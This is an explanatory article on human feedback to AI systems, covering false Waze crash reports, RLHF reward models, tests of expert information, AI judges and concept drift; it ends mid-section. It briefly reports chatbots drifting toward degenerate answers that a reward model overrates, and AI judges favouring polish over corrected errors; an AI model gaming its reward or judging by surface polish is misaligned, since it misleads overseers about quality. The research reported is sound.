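# Human feedback to AI systems: what it can correct, and what happens when the people who give it have interests of their own

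## What is human feedback to an AI system, and who supplies it?

Human feedback to an AI system is any judgement, correction, report or piece of data that a person gives to the system and that changes what it does, immediately or after more training. Chatbot developers collect it by asking people which of two answers they prefer. A bank gets it whenever a loan officer rejects the software's recommendation. These systems have a human in the loop, a person who rates, corrects or approves the system's output, or supplies it with data, during training or use. The person who gives the feedback is the supplier, and the organisation that runs the system and decides how to use the feedback is the operator.

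Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, use "human in the loop" more narrowly, for systems in which the machine decides and people guide it, such as a video recommender that takes corrections. They use "AI in the loop" when a person makes the decision and software only advises, as when a physician uses a diagnostic tool. They acknowledge that much of the literature doesn't distinguish between the two. The wider sense is more useful for studying feedback, because people supply information in both kinds of system.

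### The Waze case

Waze, a navigation app owned by Google, depends on its drivers for nearly everything it shows. Their phones send position readings, which Waze uses to calculate how fast traffic is moving. Drivers can also report what they see, and they report an accident about every two seconds, according to Google's *Crash history alerts arrive to the Waze map*. Those accident reports feed an AI feature that warns drivers of crash-prone roads.

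The reports matter because position readings leave gaps. If a lorry overturns and no Waze user has driven on that road since, the readings still show a clear road. This is a blind spot, a kind of case in which a system is wrong and nothing in its data or confidence shows it. The first driver to see the lorry has private information, meaning something the person giving feedback knows that is not in the system's data.

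In 2016 Timothy Connor, a water engineer in Takoma Park, Maryland, admitted to abusing this arrangement, according to the Daily Herald's *Traffic-weary homeowners and Waze are at war, again*, a reprint from the Washington Post. A months-long road repair had begun nearby, with a marked detour several blocks from his house. Roadworks are an example of drift, a change in the world that makes what a system learned earlier less accurate. The old route was no longer the fastest, and Waze and other apps found a new one along Connor's street. One afternoon he counted a car every two seconds, with only one lane open between the parked vehicles.

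Connor complained to the town's public works and police departments. He and his neighbours put up signs, and their councilman tried to get Google Maps to take note of the official detour. None of it stopped the cars. So every rush hour Connor falsely reported a wreck, a speed trap or some other blockage. After two weeks Waze shut him out, and he said the campaign "didn't do much."

Connor had a conflict of interest because he stood to gain from a different output than the operator wanted. Waze wanted the quickest legal route for its drivers, and Connor wanted a quiet street. He responded with opportunistic behaviour, which means knowingly giving careless, slanted or false feedback, or withholding it, for one's own benefit. Both terms apply whether or not he was right about the street. He did know something relevant, which was that the street was narrow, full of dog walkers and basketball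 hoops, and a poor place for commuters. But a feedback channel includes the question asked, who may answer and what the operator does with the answer. The channel that moved traffic was for reporting crashes and blockages. Connor could not use it to report that the street couldn't handle the traffic, so he sent a false report instead.

There is little evidence either way on how well such lies worked. Rogers (2014), in *People finding their 'waze' to once-hidden streets*, an Associated Press report from Los Angeles, found many angry residents who had heard of neighbours reporting fake crashes, but none who would admit to doing it. A Gizmodo reporter, in *Is It Really Possible To Trick Waze To Keep Traffic Off Your Street*, could not find a culprit either. Connor's confession is therefore useful evidence, but he is one man judging his own results. Traffic on his street eased only when the roadworks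 ended, and even then it stayed at three or four times its old level.

Waze's spokeswoman, Julie Mossler, told reporters that the next ten drivers down the street would cancel a false report, mostly without touching their phones, because their normal speed would contradict it. She told Gizmodo that Waze also gives more weight to long-standing users and ignores phones that are not moving with traffic. She offered no measurements. *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2015) reports the one independent test that bears on her claim, and its results partly support it. False events lasted about half an hour on empty roads, and contradicting data cleared them quickly unless the false sources outnumbered the rest.

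Mossler's argument is weakest on empty roads. A commenter on Schneier's *Waze Data Poisoning* (2016), a security specialist's blog post about the affair, observed that a successful false closure report sends drivers elsewhere, which removes the people who would have contradicted it. The commenter allowed that Waze has other ways to clear reports. Still, the ten-driver defence is strongest where a false report has already failed to divert anyone, as on Connor's street, where heavy traffic continued.

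Waze's current help page, *Report a crash*, describes two safeguards. When drivers tap "Not there", the report stays on the map for less time. Waze may also block people it suspects of excessive reporting, for 24 hours at first, then 7 days, then 30. The second safeguard depends on how often someone reports, so a resident who files false reports only occasionally would not be blocked.

### Error, disagreement and opportunism

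Some bad feedback is honest. A driver who reports a crash on the wrong side of a motorway has made an honest error, and would withdraw the report on learning the facts. Honest disagreement can remain even when everyone knows the facts. Two people may read the same pair of chatbot answers and prefer different ones, because one likes a short answer and the other a thorough one, and neither is mistaken. Opportunistic feedback comes from someone who knows the facts but reports something else, or who never checks them because checking takes effort. Examples include a rater who clicks at random to finish early and a contractor who has a chatbot do the rating.

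Raters often disagree, even when they have good reason to be careful. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rate answers for its InstructGPT models, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that they agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In an earlier project on summaries, researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. If researchers who care about the outcome disagree on about a quarter of cases, similar disagreement among contractors is weak evidence that they were careless.

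The remedy depends on whether the problem is error, disagreement or opportunism. Independent errors tend to cancel out as an operator collects more answers. When people disagree, more answers only show how many people hold each view, and someone must still decide whose preference counts. Collecting more answers may even increase opportunism if everyone answering has the same reason to lie.

### Forms of feedback

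The most common form of feedback in chatbot training is the comparison, in which a person sees two or more outputs and picks the best. A rating scores one output on its own. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that developers tend to prefer comparisons because people who rate single outputs have to keep their scale consistent from one day to the next, whereas people who compare outputs can judge them against each other. Ranking more outputs provides more information than comparing a pair, but it takes more concentration.

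Other forms ask the supplier to produce something. In a demonstration, a person does the task and the system imitates it. In a correction, the person takes the system's flawed attempt and improves it. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) writes a correction as a change $\Delta\xi$ to a stretch of behaviour $\xi$, such that

$$\xi + \Delta\xi \succ \xi,$$

where $\succ$ means "is better than". So every correction contains a comparison, plus the direction in which to move. Demonstrations usually cover a whole task and corrections a few steps of it, according to *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Demonstrations have a drawback that is easy to overlook: as Kaufmann and colleagues note, people often do not act in the way they would want a machine to act. A system that copies a driver's habits may copy the speeding.

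In an override, a person replaces the system's recommendation with their own. This resembles a correction, but it takes effect in a real case, such as a decision about who gets a loan or a hospital bed. An emergency stop is cruder. It shows that something was going wrong but gives little indication of what would have been right, so Kaufmann and colleagues class it as a supplement to other feedback.

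Incident reports, such as reports of crashes on Waze, add events that the system's data doesn't include. Contributed data is the loosest category and includes photographs, documents and the position readings of a phone on a dashboard. Much of it is implicit, meaning it is a by-product of something the person was doing anyway. This makes implicit feedback plentiful, but it is harder to interpret. For example, a slow car may mean a traffic jam or a driver looking for a house number.

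People can also explain their judgments in writing. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) cites a finding that written feedback takes labellers only about three times as long as stating a preference and provides far more detail. Standard training methods at the time made little use of that detail, because a sentence is harder to convert into a score than a choice between two answers.

### Who the suppliers are

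| Supplier | Typically knows | Typically wants |
|---|---|---|
| Paid rater | The operator's guidelines, and how an answer reads to a careful stranger | Pay for the time spent, and more work next week |
| Employee who works with the system | The case at hand, including facts that nobody entered in the record | To get through the workload, avoid blame and keep the job |
| User | What the request meant, and whether the answer worked | A useful answer now, or sometimes just an agreeable one |
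| Person affected by the decision | Their own circumstances | A decision in their favour |

One person can hold several of these positions. Connor, for example, was a user of Waze only because it affected him. Business owners who post false reviews of their competitors, which Wang and colleagues mention, are in a similar situation.

Paid raters have the least at stake in any single answer, and they are also the furthest from the facts. The contractors in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* mostly judged answers to requests they had not written, and the paper acknowledges that they may have misread what the user wanted. A resident of Connor's street knows it better than any contractor could, and cares far more about what the app does with it. People with relevant knowledge often have an interest in the outcome too, so an operator who listens only to disinterested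 people loses much of the private information that made feedback worth collecting. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that a system that takes human advice must estimate each adviser's credibility.

### From comparisons to behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. In a game, the reward can be the score. Nobody can write a formula that scores answers to arbitrary questions, so developers estimate the reward from human judgements. Training a system on this estimated reward is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes it as the predominant method for aligning large language models. The InstructGPT paper sets out the standard procedure.

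It begins with demonstrations. Contractors wrote good answers, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate them, on about 13,000 prompts.

Next, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each ranking yields between 6 and 36 comparisons. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number predicting how strongly people would prefer that answer.

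The link between choices and numbers is the Bradley-Terry model. In the version that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives, each item has a hidden strength $p$, and a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

Strengths must be positive, which is awkward for a model that may output any number, so developers write $p_i = e^{r_i}$ and work with the score $r_i$. The formula becomes

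$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

If two answers have scores of 2 and 1, the first should win about 73% of the time, because $e^2/(e^2 + e^1) \approx 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72) \approx 0.73$. The match with the agreement rate among researchers is a coincidence. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

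Training runs this backwards. The choices are known and the scores are not, so the algorithm adjusts the reward model until the choices that people actually made come out as probable as possible. For each pair, with $r_w$ the score of the winner and $r_l$ that of the loser, it tries to shrink the loss

$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}.$$

If the first answer scores 2 and the second scores 1, the loss is about 0.31 when the rater chose the first and 1.31 when the rater chose the second. A surprising choice therefore changes the scores more than an expected one.

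In the last stage the chatbot answers fresh prompts, about 31,000 of them in OpenAI's case, and the reward model scores the answers with no person involved. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty from the score,

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the chatbot gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, before or after this training, and $\beta$ sets how strict the penalty is. Without it, as Rawat explains, the chatbot drifts towards degenerate answers that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers can then gather comparisons on the improved chatbot and repeat the cycle. A rater's vote thus reaches far beyond the answers that the rater saw, because the reward model applies it to prompts that no person ever judged.

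Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot on the comparisons themselves, still using the Bradley-Terry formula. Other methods have a language model make the comparisons, in some cases guided by written principles. People then choose the judging model and any principles instead of comparing responses themselves.

The formula treats a vote against the stronger answer as noise, whatever its cause. Suppose 100 people compare the pair above and 73 choose the first answer. The best-fitting gap between the scores is $\log(73/27)$, or about 1. If ten of the 73 vote for the second answer instead, the count becomes 63 to 37 and the gap falls to about 0.53, whether those ten misread the answer, sincerely prefer it, or voted without reading.

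## What can people tell a system that it cannot find out itself?

More data fixes many blind spots. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes an image classifier trained on photographs in which all the dogs are black and all the cats are white or brown. Colour separates the two animals perfectly there, so the classifier may learn to use colour alone and then label a white dog a cat with high confidence. More photographs of black dogs won't help. But the photographs also show noses and whiskers, and the classifier can learn to use these features instead if someone supplies enough labelled photographs of white dogs.

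A blind spot is harder to remove when the deciding fact is missing from the data. For example, blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, but the standard risk score for patients who arrive at hospital with internal bleeding does not include whether they take these drugs. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) points out that the patient's health record may not mention the drug either, particularly if the patient has had little contact with the health system. A physician can ask the patient, but a model trained on ten million such records would still assign the same risk to two patients with matching records, even if only one of them takes blood thinners.

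### The nurse's flag

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will have to return within a month of going home. A hundred patients have identical records, and 20% of patients with that record return within a month. The best forecast anyone can make from the record is 20% for each of them.

A common measure of a forecast is its squared error, the average of (outcome − forecast)², where the outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Here it is

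$$0.2 \times (1-0.2)^2 + 0.8 \times (0-0.2)^2 = 0.16.$$

If the hospital has to estimate the 20% from $n$ earlier patients, the expected error is slightly larger, $0.16 \times (1 + 1/n)$, which is 0.1616 with 100 earlier patients and 0.16002 with 10,000. More data of the same kind brings the expected error closer to 0.16 but never below it.

Now a nurse talks to the hundred patients and flags 30 of them, perhaps because they have nobody at home to help with their medicines. Half of the flagged patients fail, which is 15 people. The other 5 failures are among the 70 unflagged patients, a rate of about 7%. The hospital can now forecast 50% for the first group and 7% for the second, and the squared error becomes

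$$0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{5}{70} \times \tfrac{65}{70} \approx 0.12.$$

About a quarter of the error has gone. The general rule behind this is a standard identity. If $Y$ is the outcome, $X$ the record and $F$ the flag, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X, F) \mid X\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, F] \mid X\big).$$

The left side is the error of the best forecast from the record alone (0.16). The middle term is the error that remains when the forecast uses both the record and the nurse's flag (0.121), and the last term is the error that the flag removes (0.039). The hospital could also add a field for help at home to its records, and the model could then learn from it directly, but somebody would first have to notice that the field is missing.

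Read as yes-or-no predictions, the nurse's flags are right about 80 patients, the 15 who were flagged and failed and the 65 who were not flagged and did not fail. This is no better than a model that predicts that nobody will fail. A more cautious nurse might flag 40 patients and catch 18 of the failures. She would be right about only 76 patients, fewer than the model, because of her 22 false alarms. Yet her flags would reduce the squared error slightly further, to 0.118, because only 2 of her 60 unflagged patients would fail. The hospital can read each of her flags as a 45% risk rather than a definite prediction of failure.

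### Testing whether experts add information

A nurse who flags 30 patients at random will still be right about some of them. About 6 will fail, but that is the same 20% rate as among everyone else, so her flags are worthless. The hospital needs a way to tell her from the other two nurses, and it can't do so by comparing their accuracy with the model's, because the most informative nurse was less accurate than the model.

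The test in *Auditing for Human Expertise* starts from the null hypothesis that the expert adds nothing:

$$H_0: \; Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X,$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the expert's prediction and $\perp$ means "is independent of". Among cases with the same recorded features, in other words, knowing what the expert predicted doesn't help anyone to guess the outcome.

To test this, an analyst pairs up cases whose recorded features are identical, or as close as possible. For each pair the analyst tosses a coin, and on heads swaps the two expert predictions while leaving the outcomes alone. If the null hypothesis is true, the swapped data should look as good as the real data, because it made no difference which of the two cases got which prediction. The analyst repeats the exercise $K$ times, counts the expert's errors in every version, and calculates

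$$\tau = \frac{\text{number of swapped versions with fewer errors than the real data}}{K},$$

breaking ties at random. A very small $\tau$ means that luck rarely does as well as the expert did, and it works as a p-value. The analyst never has to model how the expert thinks or choose a particular algorithm as the rival.

Alur and colleagues ran the test on 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which adds up points for nine characteristics such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. They treated a physician's decision to admit a patient as a prediction that the patient would have an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home.

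| Rule | Patients admitted | Decisions correct | Bad outcomes caught | Safe patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The physicians were much less accurate than the score. Only about 42% of patients had a bad outcome, so a doctor who admits 86% will often be wrong. But using the score's most accurate cut-off would have meant sending home 27% of the patients who went on to have a bad outcome, which the physicians were evidently trying to avoid.

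The test found strong evidence that the physicians knew something the score did not include. Most of the 1,000 pairs of patients with identical features were uninformative, because the physicians treated both patients alike or because both fared alike. In 44 pairs, the physicians admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. In 42 of those 44, they had correctly admitted the one with the bad outcome. The p-value was below 0.001 with 500 pairs or more, but 0.061 with only 100 pairs.

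Luck is unlikely to explain 42 out of 44. A more serious worry is that the decision may affect the outcome. An urgent endoscopy is easier to arrange for a patient already in hospital, so admission itself could make the procedure more likely and make the physicians seem to have foreseen it. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test ignores such effects. The worry is smaller because a different doctor, a gastrointestinal specialist, usually decides on the procedure, and because the data include discharged patients who came back. The result also concerns only nine features, so a model with the whole health record might recover some of what the physicians knew. And even if doctors' decisions contain extra information, doctors may not overrule software well, which field studies of overrides can test.

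### Using judgement only where algorithms cannot tell cases apart

An operator who knows that experts have extra information still has to decide which cases to ask them about. Each case may have few exact matches. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) grouped 2,893 of the bleeding patients by the same nine features and got 669 groups, most with only a handful of patients. X-rays are even harder to group this way, because hardly any two are identical.

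Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, use a looser standard. They choose a class $\mathcal{F}$ of algorithms that would be practical for the task, and look for groups of cases that none of those algorithms can usefully tell apart. A group $S$ qualifies if, for every algorithm $f$ in the class,

$$\big|\mathrm{Cov}(f(X), Y \mid X \in S)\big| \le \alpha,$$

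where $\alpha$ is a small number. Within such a group, a higher prediction from any of the algorithms has almost no linear relation to the outcome. The operator splits all cases into groups of this kind and then, separately in each group, fits a simple regression of past outcomes on the expert's judgements. If the expert's judgement is uninformative in a group, the regression gives it a weight of zero and the expert drops out. If it is informative, the new forecast beats every algorithm in the class:

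$$\text{error with expert} + 4\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y, \hat{Y})^2 \;\le\; \text{error of any } f \in \mathcal{F} + 2\alpha.$$

Both errors and the covariance refer to cases inside the group.

The first nurse's patients have identical records, so $\alpha$ is zero. The covariance between her flag and failure is $0.15 - 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.09$, which guarantees an improvement of at least $4 \times 0.09^2 \approx 0.032$. The true gain from the regression is the squared covariance divided by the variance of the flag, $0.0081/0.21 \approx 0.039$, as before. The bound has a factor of 4 because a quantity between 0 and 1 never has a variance above ¼, so dividing by the variance gives at least four times the squared covariance.

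Alur and colleagues compared eight algorithms from a public competition with three radiologists at detecting a collapsed lung in 500 chest X-rays. Overall, the radiologists did no better than the algorithms. But all eight algorithms predicted a collapse in 148 of the X-rays (29.6%), so their predictions could not distinguish the patients in that group who had a collapsed lung from those who didn't. The radiologists could do so to some extent. They correctly cleared 43%, 48% and 19% of the patients without a collapsed lung, but missed 16%, 27% and 7% of those with one.

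These radiologists saw the same images as the algorithms and had no private information, so a better algorithm might remove their advantage. The study also treated the majority vote of five other radiologists as the correct answer, so some of the advantage may come from habits that radiologists share. In a second task, people looked at photographs of groups who had just attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether they had succeeded. An algorithm that used 33 features of each photograph, such as the number and ages of the people, was right 72.2% of the time, against 67.3% for the best set of human guessers. The human guesses still helped predict success within sets of photographs that simple decision trees could not divide any further.

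The gains can be small in practice. When Alur and colleagues returned to the bleeding patients, they formed seven groups and found that physicians' decisions still predicted outcomes within them. Yet adding those decisions lowered the squared error on 724 held-out patients only from 0.144 to 0.136, well within the margin of error. A policy that consulted physicians in just one of the seven groups looked better, automating 86% of decisions and cutting unnecessary admissions among safe patients from 77.0% to 53.6%. But it caught 97.4% of bad outcomes, below the clinical consensus minimum of 99%. Alur and colleagues also compared all 2,187 possible policies on the same 724 patients, so the best-looking ones would probably do somewhat worse on new patients. The method also assumes that the relation between judgement and outcome stays the same, so it doesn't address feedback that arrives after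 conditions have changed.

### Users' corrections and AI judges

It is less obvious that a chatbot's user knows anything the chatbot doesn't. Large language models are trained on far more text than anyone could read, and they can often improve an answer when asked to try again. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) measures what users' complaints add beyond this.

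In the first part of their study, they planted the errors. They took 500 difficult requests, on subjects such as software, mathematics and logic, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model that they presumed to be correct. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then wrote four flawed versions of each answer: one reversed cause and effect, one left out a crucial detail, one swapped a name or number, and one inverted a piece of logic. In one example, a database command that should delete only inactive accounts loses its condition and deletes every account. Gemini also wrote the short complaint that a user might type, including the fix. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, then each revised the 2,000 flawed answers, once with the complaint and once without.

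The second part used 1,000 complaints from real conversations. One model picked out the places where users repeated a request, corrected an answer or questioned it. Another discarded complaints that would not help anyone else, such as one from a user who asked for a pasta recipe and only afterwards mentioned that it should be vegan. Slightly under half passed this filter.

In both parts a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the complaint and decided whether each revision had dealt with it.

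| Errors | Model revising | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted | Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

(The paper's main text gives 42.7% and 77.9% for Qwen on planted errors, which doesn't affect the conclusion.) Even telling a model only that its answer was wrong raised the resolution rate by about 3 points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen. But when the planted error reversed cause and effect, the same feedback lowered Gemini's success rate from about 85% to 80%.

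Don-Yehiya and colleagues then showed Gemini 3.1 Pro the conversation and the two revisions, without the complaint, and asked which revision was better. Developers commonly use AI judges this way. For the real conversations, the judge preferred Gemini 3 Flash's revision without feedback 55% of the time and its revision with feedback 33% of the time. The rest were ties.

A judge could have good reasons for that if both revisions had fixed the problem, so the researchers looked only at cases where the revision with feedback had fixed it and the other had not. On real conversations, the judge picked the corrected answer in 34% of these cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen. On planted errors, the figures were about 55% and 81%.

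The judge could detect the planted errors when little else differed, preferring the original answer to its spoiled version 97% to 99% of the time. But two revisions differ in many ways, and revisions made without feedback contained a larger share of changes to tone and layout. The judge seems to have rewarded the polish and overlooked the error. It also tended to miss errors that a similar model had missed. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it chose the corrected one in 88% of cases where Gemini could fix the original error unaided, and in 72% of cases where Gemini had needed feedback.

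The tests with planted errors give cleaner evidence, but their feedback was simulated. The model that wrote each complaint had just created the error and knew exactly how to fix it, whereas real users are often vague and sometimes mistaken. The main weakness of the results from real conversations is the measurement of whether a revision had dealt with the complaint. When annotators checked 63 of those verdicts, Cohen's kappa, apparently between the annotators and the AI checker, was only 0.24, compared with 0.81 on planted errors. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The figures of 34% and 54% depend on these doubtful verdicts, because the verdicts determined which cases counted.

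The evaluation is also somewhat circular, because the checker assessed whether a revision had dealt with the complaint, and only one of the two revisions was written with the complaint in view. Even with the filter, the pairwise judge may have lacked the information to identify what a real user was unhappy about. No human made the pairwise comparisons, because annotators found the long, technical answers too hard to compare. The study revised individual answers and trained no model, so the expectation that its results carry over to training is untested.

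There is therefore good evidence that feedback on planted errors helps, and it probably helps in real conversations too, though how much is uncertain. The title overstates the finding, because the o3 model had itself produced the correct answers and the judge recognised most planted errors in a plain comparison. For those errors, feedback mainly pointed a model to something it could have detected.

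### Replacing human raters with AI raters

This distinction matters for developers who have a language model compare answers in place of people. An AI rater can do this well when the text contains everything needed to judge an answer and the rater is much more capable than the model it rates. In a smaller trial with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the corrected revision 95% of the time. Developers of the most capable models don't have a much stronger model to use as a rater, so their rater is likely to share the blind spots of the model in training.

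Several AI raters are a weak safeguard if they learned from similar data, because their agreement may only mean that they share an error. In the X-ray study, all eight algorithms agreed on exactly the cases where human judgement added most. When the deciding fact is private, as with blood thinners or a user's circumstances, improving the rater cannot supply it.

AI raters can also mislead an operator about whether human feedback is worth collecting. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think this has already happened. An earlier study by Yuhan Liu and colleagues found that answers regenerated from scratch scored better than answers that used the user's feedback, but a learned reward model did the scoring. A fairer comparison would have people who know the facts check whether the reported problem is gone, separately from judging style. An operator could then use AI raters for most ratings and keep human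 raters for cases where people know something that the text doesn't contain.

### Sending people to look for confident errors

All of this feedback concerns cases that a person happened to see. Operators have long used a model's uncertainty to choose which cases to show people. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* gives the example of a photograph that may or may not show a cat, which a person checks only if the model is unsure. This process misses confident errors, which researchers call unknown unknowns.

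Random checks find missed cases too slowly when the cases that matter are rare. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) gives the example of a classifier that keeps advertisers from appearing next to hate speech. Suppose 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech, and the classifier correctly labels 95% of the pages that contain it and 95% of those that don't. Someone inspecting pages at random will need to check about 20,000 to find one page of hate speech that the classifier missed, and will see about 1,000 false alarms in the process.

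Their alternative was to pay people to find the errors. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, submitted web addresses that they thought the classifier would get wrong. They earned one cent for every five submissions and up to 50 cents for each error, with higher payments when the classifier had been more confident. Separate, trusted judges decided what each page contained.

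The first designs failed. Workers waited up to a few hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so the researchers began to show them the classifier's label immediately. Workers then sent in harmless pages that the classifier had marked as hate speech. These pages were easy to find and of little interest. Some workers submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong about all of them. The researchers then split the work into two tasks, one for missed hate speech and one for false alarms, which let them reject useless submissions automatically.

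In the final version, 27% of submissions in the hate-speech task exposed an error, compared with 9% of pages in a sample spread evenly across the classifier's confidence levels. For a classifier of adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. About a quarter of the errors that workers found were pages that the classifier had passed as harmless with 100% confidence. A new model trained on some of the errors could predict others, which shows that the errors formed patterns. The evidence that workers found a different kind of error is stronger than the comparison of rates, which somewhat overstates the method's advantage because workers could see the verdict and drop a page before submitting it. Attenberg and colleagues also don't report the cost of each error found.

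Lakkaraju and colleagues automated the search and left people only the job of giving the right answer. Their method takes cases that the model classified with high confidence and groups them by similar features and similar confidence. It first sends one case from each group to a person, and after that picks the group $i$ with the highest value of

$$\bar{u}(i) + b(i),$$

where $\bar{u}(i)$ is the average return from that group so far (errors found, minus the cost of asking) and $b(i)$ is a bonus for groups that it has hardly sampled. Recent answers count for more, because every error found leaves fewer behind. If one white dog turns out to be labelled a cat, the method soon asks about others.

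This works only if blind spots cluster and the recorded features describe them, as a photograph shows whiteness. Lakkaraju and colleagues note that if the features don't distinguish the model's errors from its successes, no learning algorithm can do better than a blind search. Their method could not have found the patients on blood thinners, but a person looking for blind spots can bring in facts from outside the data.

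Later work combined the two approaches. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (2019) summarises a model's confident predictions as readable rules and challenges workers to find cases that break them. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a 2020 public contest that rewarded people for finding photographs that leading image classifiers got wrong. *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (2022) looked for confident errors in two models that predict which students will succeed in a course. It found these errors to be a serious problem across six courses, and also studied how instructors' view of a model changes once they know about them.

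## Does feedback keep a system accurate when conditions change?

A system that was accurate last year can be wrong this year even if nobody has altered it. Whether people need to label new cases depends on which conditions have changed.

Suppose a hospital's model predicts that 10% of younger patients and 30% of older patients will return within a month, and both forecasts are right. Half of the patients are older, so the overall return rate is 20%. Then a nearby clinic for the elderly closes, and the share of older patients rises to 80%. The overall return rate rises to 26%, but each forecast is still right, because a patient with a given record is as likely to return as before. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each outcome for a given input stays the same.

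Now suppose the mix of patients stays the same, but the hospital starts sending nurses to visit older patients at home. Those patients' return rate falls to 15%. An older patient with the same record as before now has a different chance of returning, which is concept drift. If $X$ is the record and $Y$ the outcome, covariate shift is a change in $P(X)$ and concept drift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$.

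*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) simulates covariate shift and concept drift to test image classifiers. It simulates covariate shift by blurring or recolouring the images while keeping their labels, and concept drift by reassigning the labels while keeping the images. Old labels are still correct under covariate shift, so an operator can reuse them and give more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. This works only if the old data contain enough such cases. A hospital that had never treated children, for example, would need new labels for them. Under concept drift, the old labels are no longer correct, and someone has to supply new ones. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), which studies software that tracks what students know, describes concept drift as perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, because it changes $P(Y \mid X)$, which is what a predictive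 model estimates.

Software can check incoming data for changes without any labels. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) describes detectors that do this and trigger retraining after any large change, whether it affects the inputs, their meaning or both. But the home visits would not change how the hospital's records look, so a detector that reads only the records would miss them. A nurse who knew about the new service could report it on the day it started.

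A person who knows why the predictions went wrong can also prevent the wrong fix. If a laboratory machine starts recording results in the wrong unit, the model's error rate rises much as it would under concept drift. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that adapting to corrupted data is an error, because the relation the model should learn has not changed. The operator should repair the machine and leave the model unchanged.

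### The cost of late labels

The hospital has to wait a month to learn whether a patient returned. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) notes that common methods for evaluating systems on changing data assume that each label arrives with its case, which rarely happens.

Suppose concept drift adds one percentage point of error each week, and labels arrive two weeks after the cases they describe. A model that the operator retrains today fits the world of two weeks ago, so it starts with 2 points of excess error. If the operator retrains every four weeks, the excess climbs from 2 points to 6 before the next retraining, and averages 4. With weekly retraining it climbs from 2 to 3 and averages 2.5. In general,

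$$\text{average excess error} = g\left(d + \frac{R}{2}\right),$$

where $g$ is the weekly growth in error, $d$ is the label delay and $R$ is the time between retrainings, both in weeks. Daily retraining would bring the average down to about 2.07 points, and no schedule gets below 2. An operator who already retrains weekly would therefore gain much more from getting labels one week sooner (1 point) than from retraining daily (0.43 points).

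This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the newest labels are enough to train on. If the model needs the last four weeks of labels, the average label is two weeks older than the newest, which adds roughly 2 points. Using fewer weeks makes the labels fresher but leaves more random error.

The same delay affects monitoring. As *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* explains, an operator can't calculate accuracy for a period until its labels arrive. If conditions changed overnight, the measured accuracy would look normal for another two weeks. This makes instant signals such as a user's thumbs-up attractive, but a thumbs-up shows that the user liked an answer, which may not mean the answer was right.

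### Cases that nobody labels

People usually have time to label only a small share of cases. In active learning, the system chooses which cases they label, most often those on which it is least certain. For a yes-or-no forecast, these are the cases with a predicted probability closest to 50%. This saves effort, because labeling a case with a predicted probability of 99% will usually confirm the forecast.

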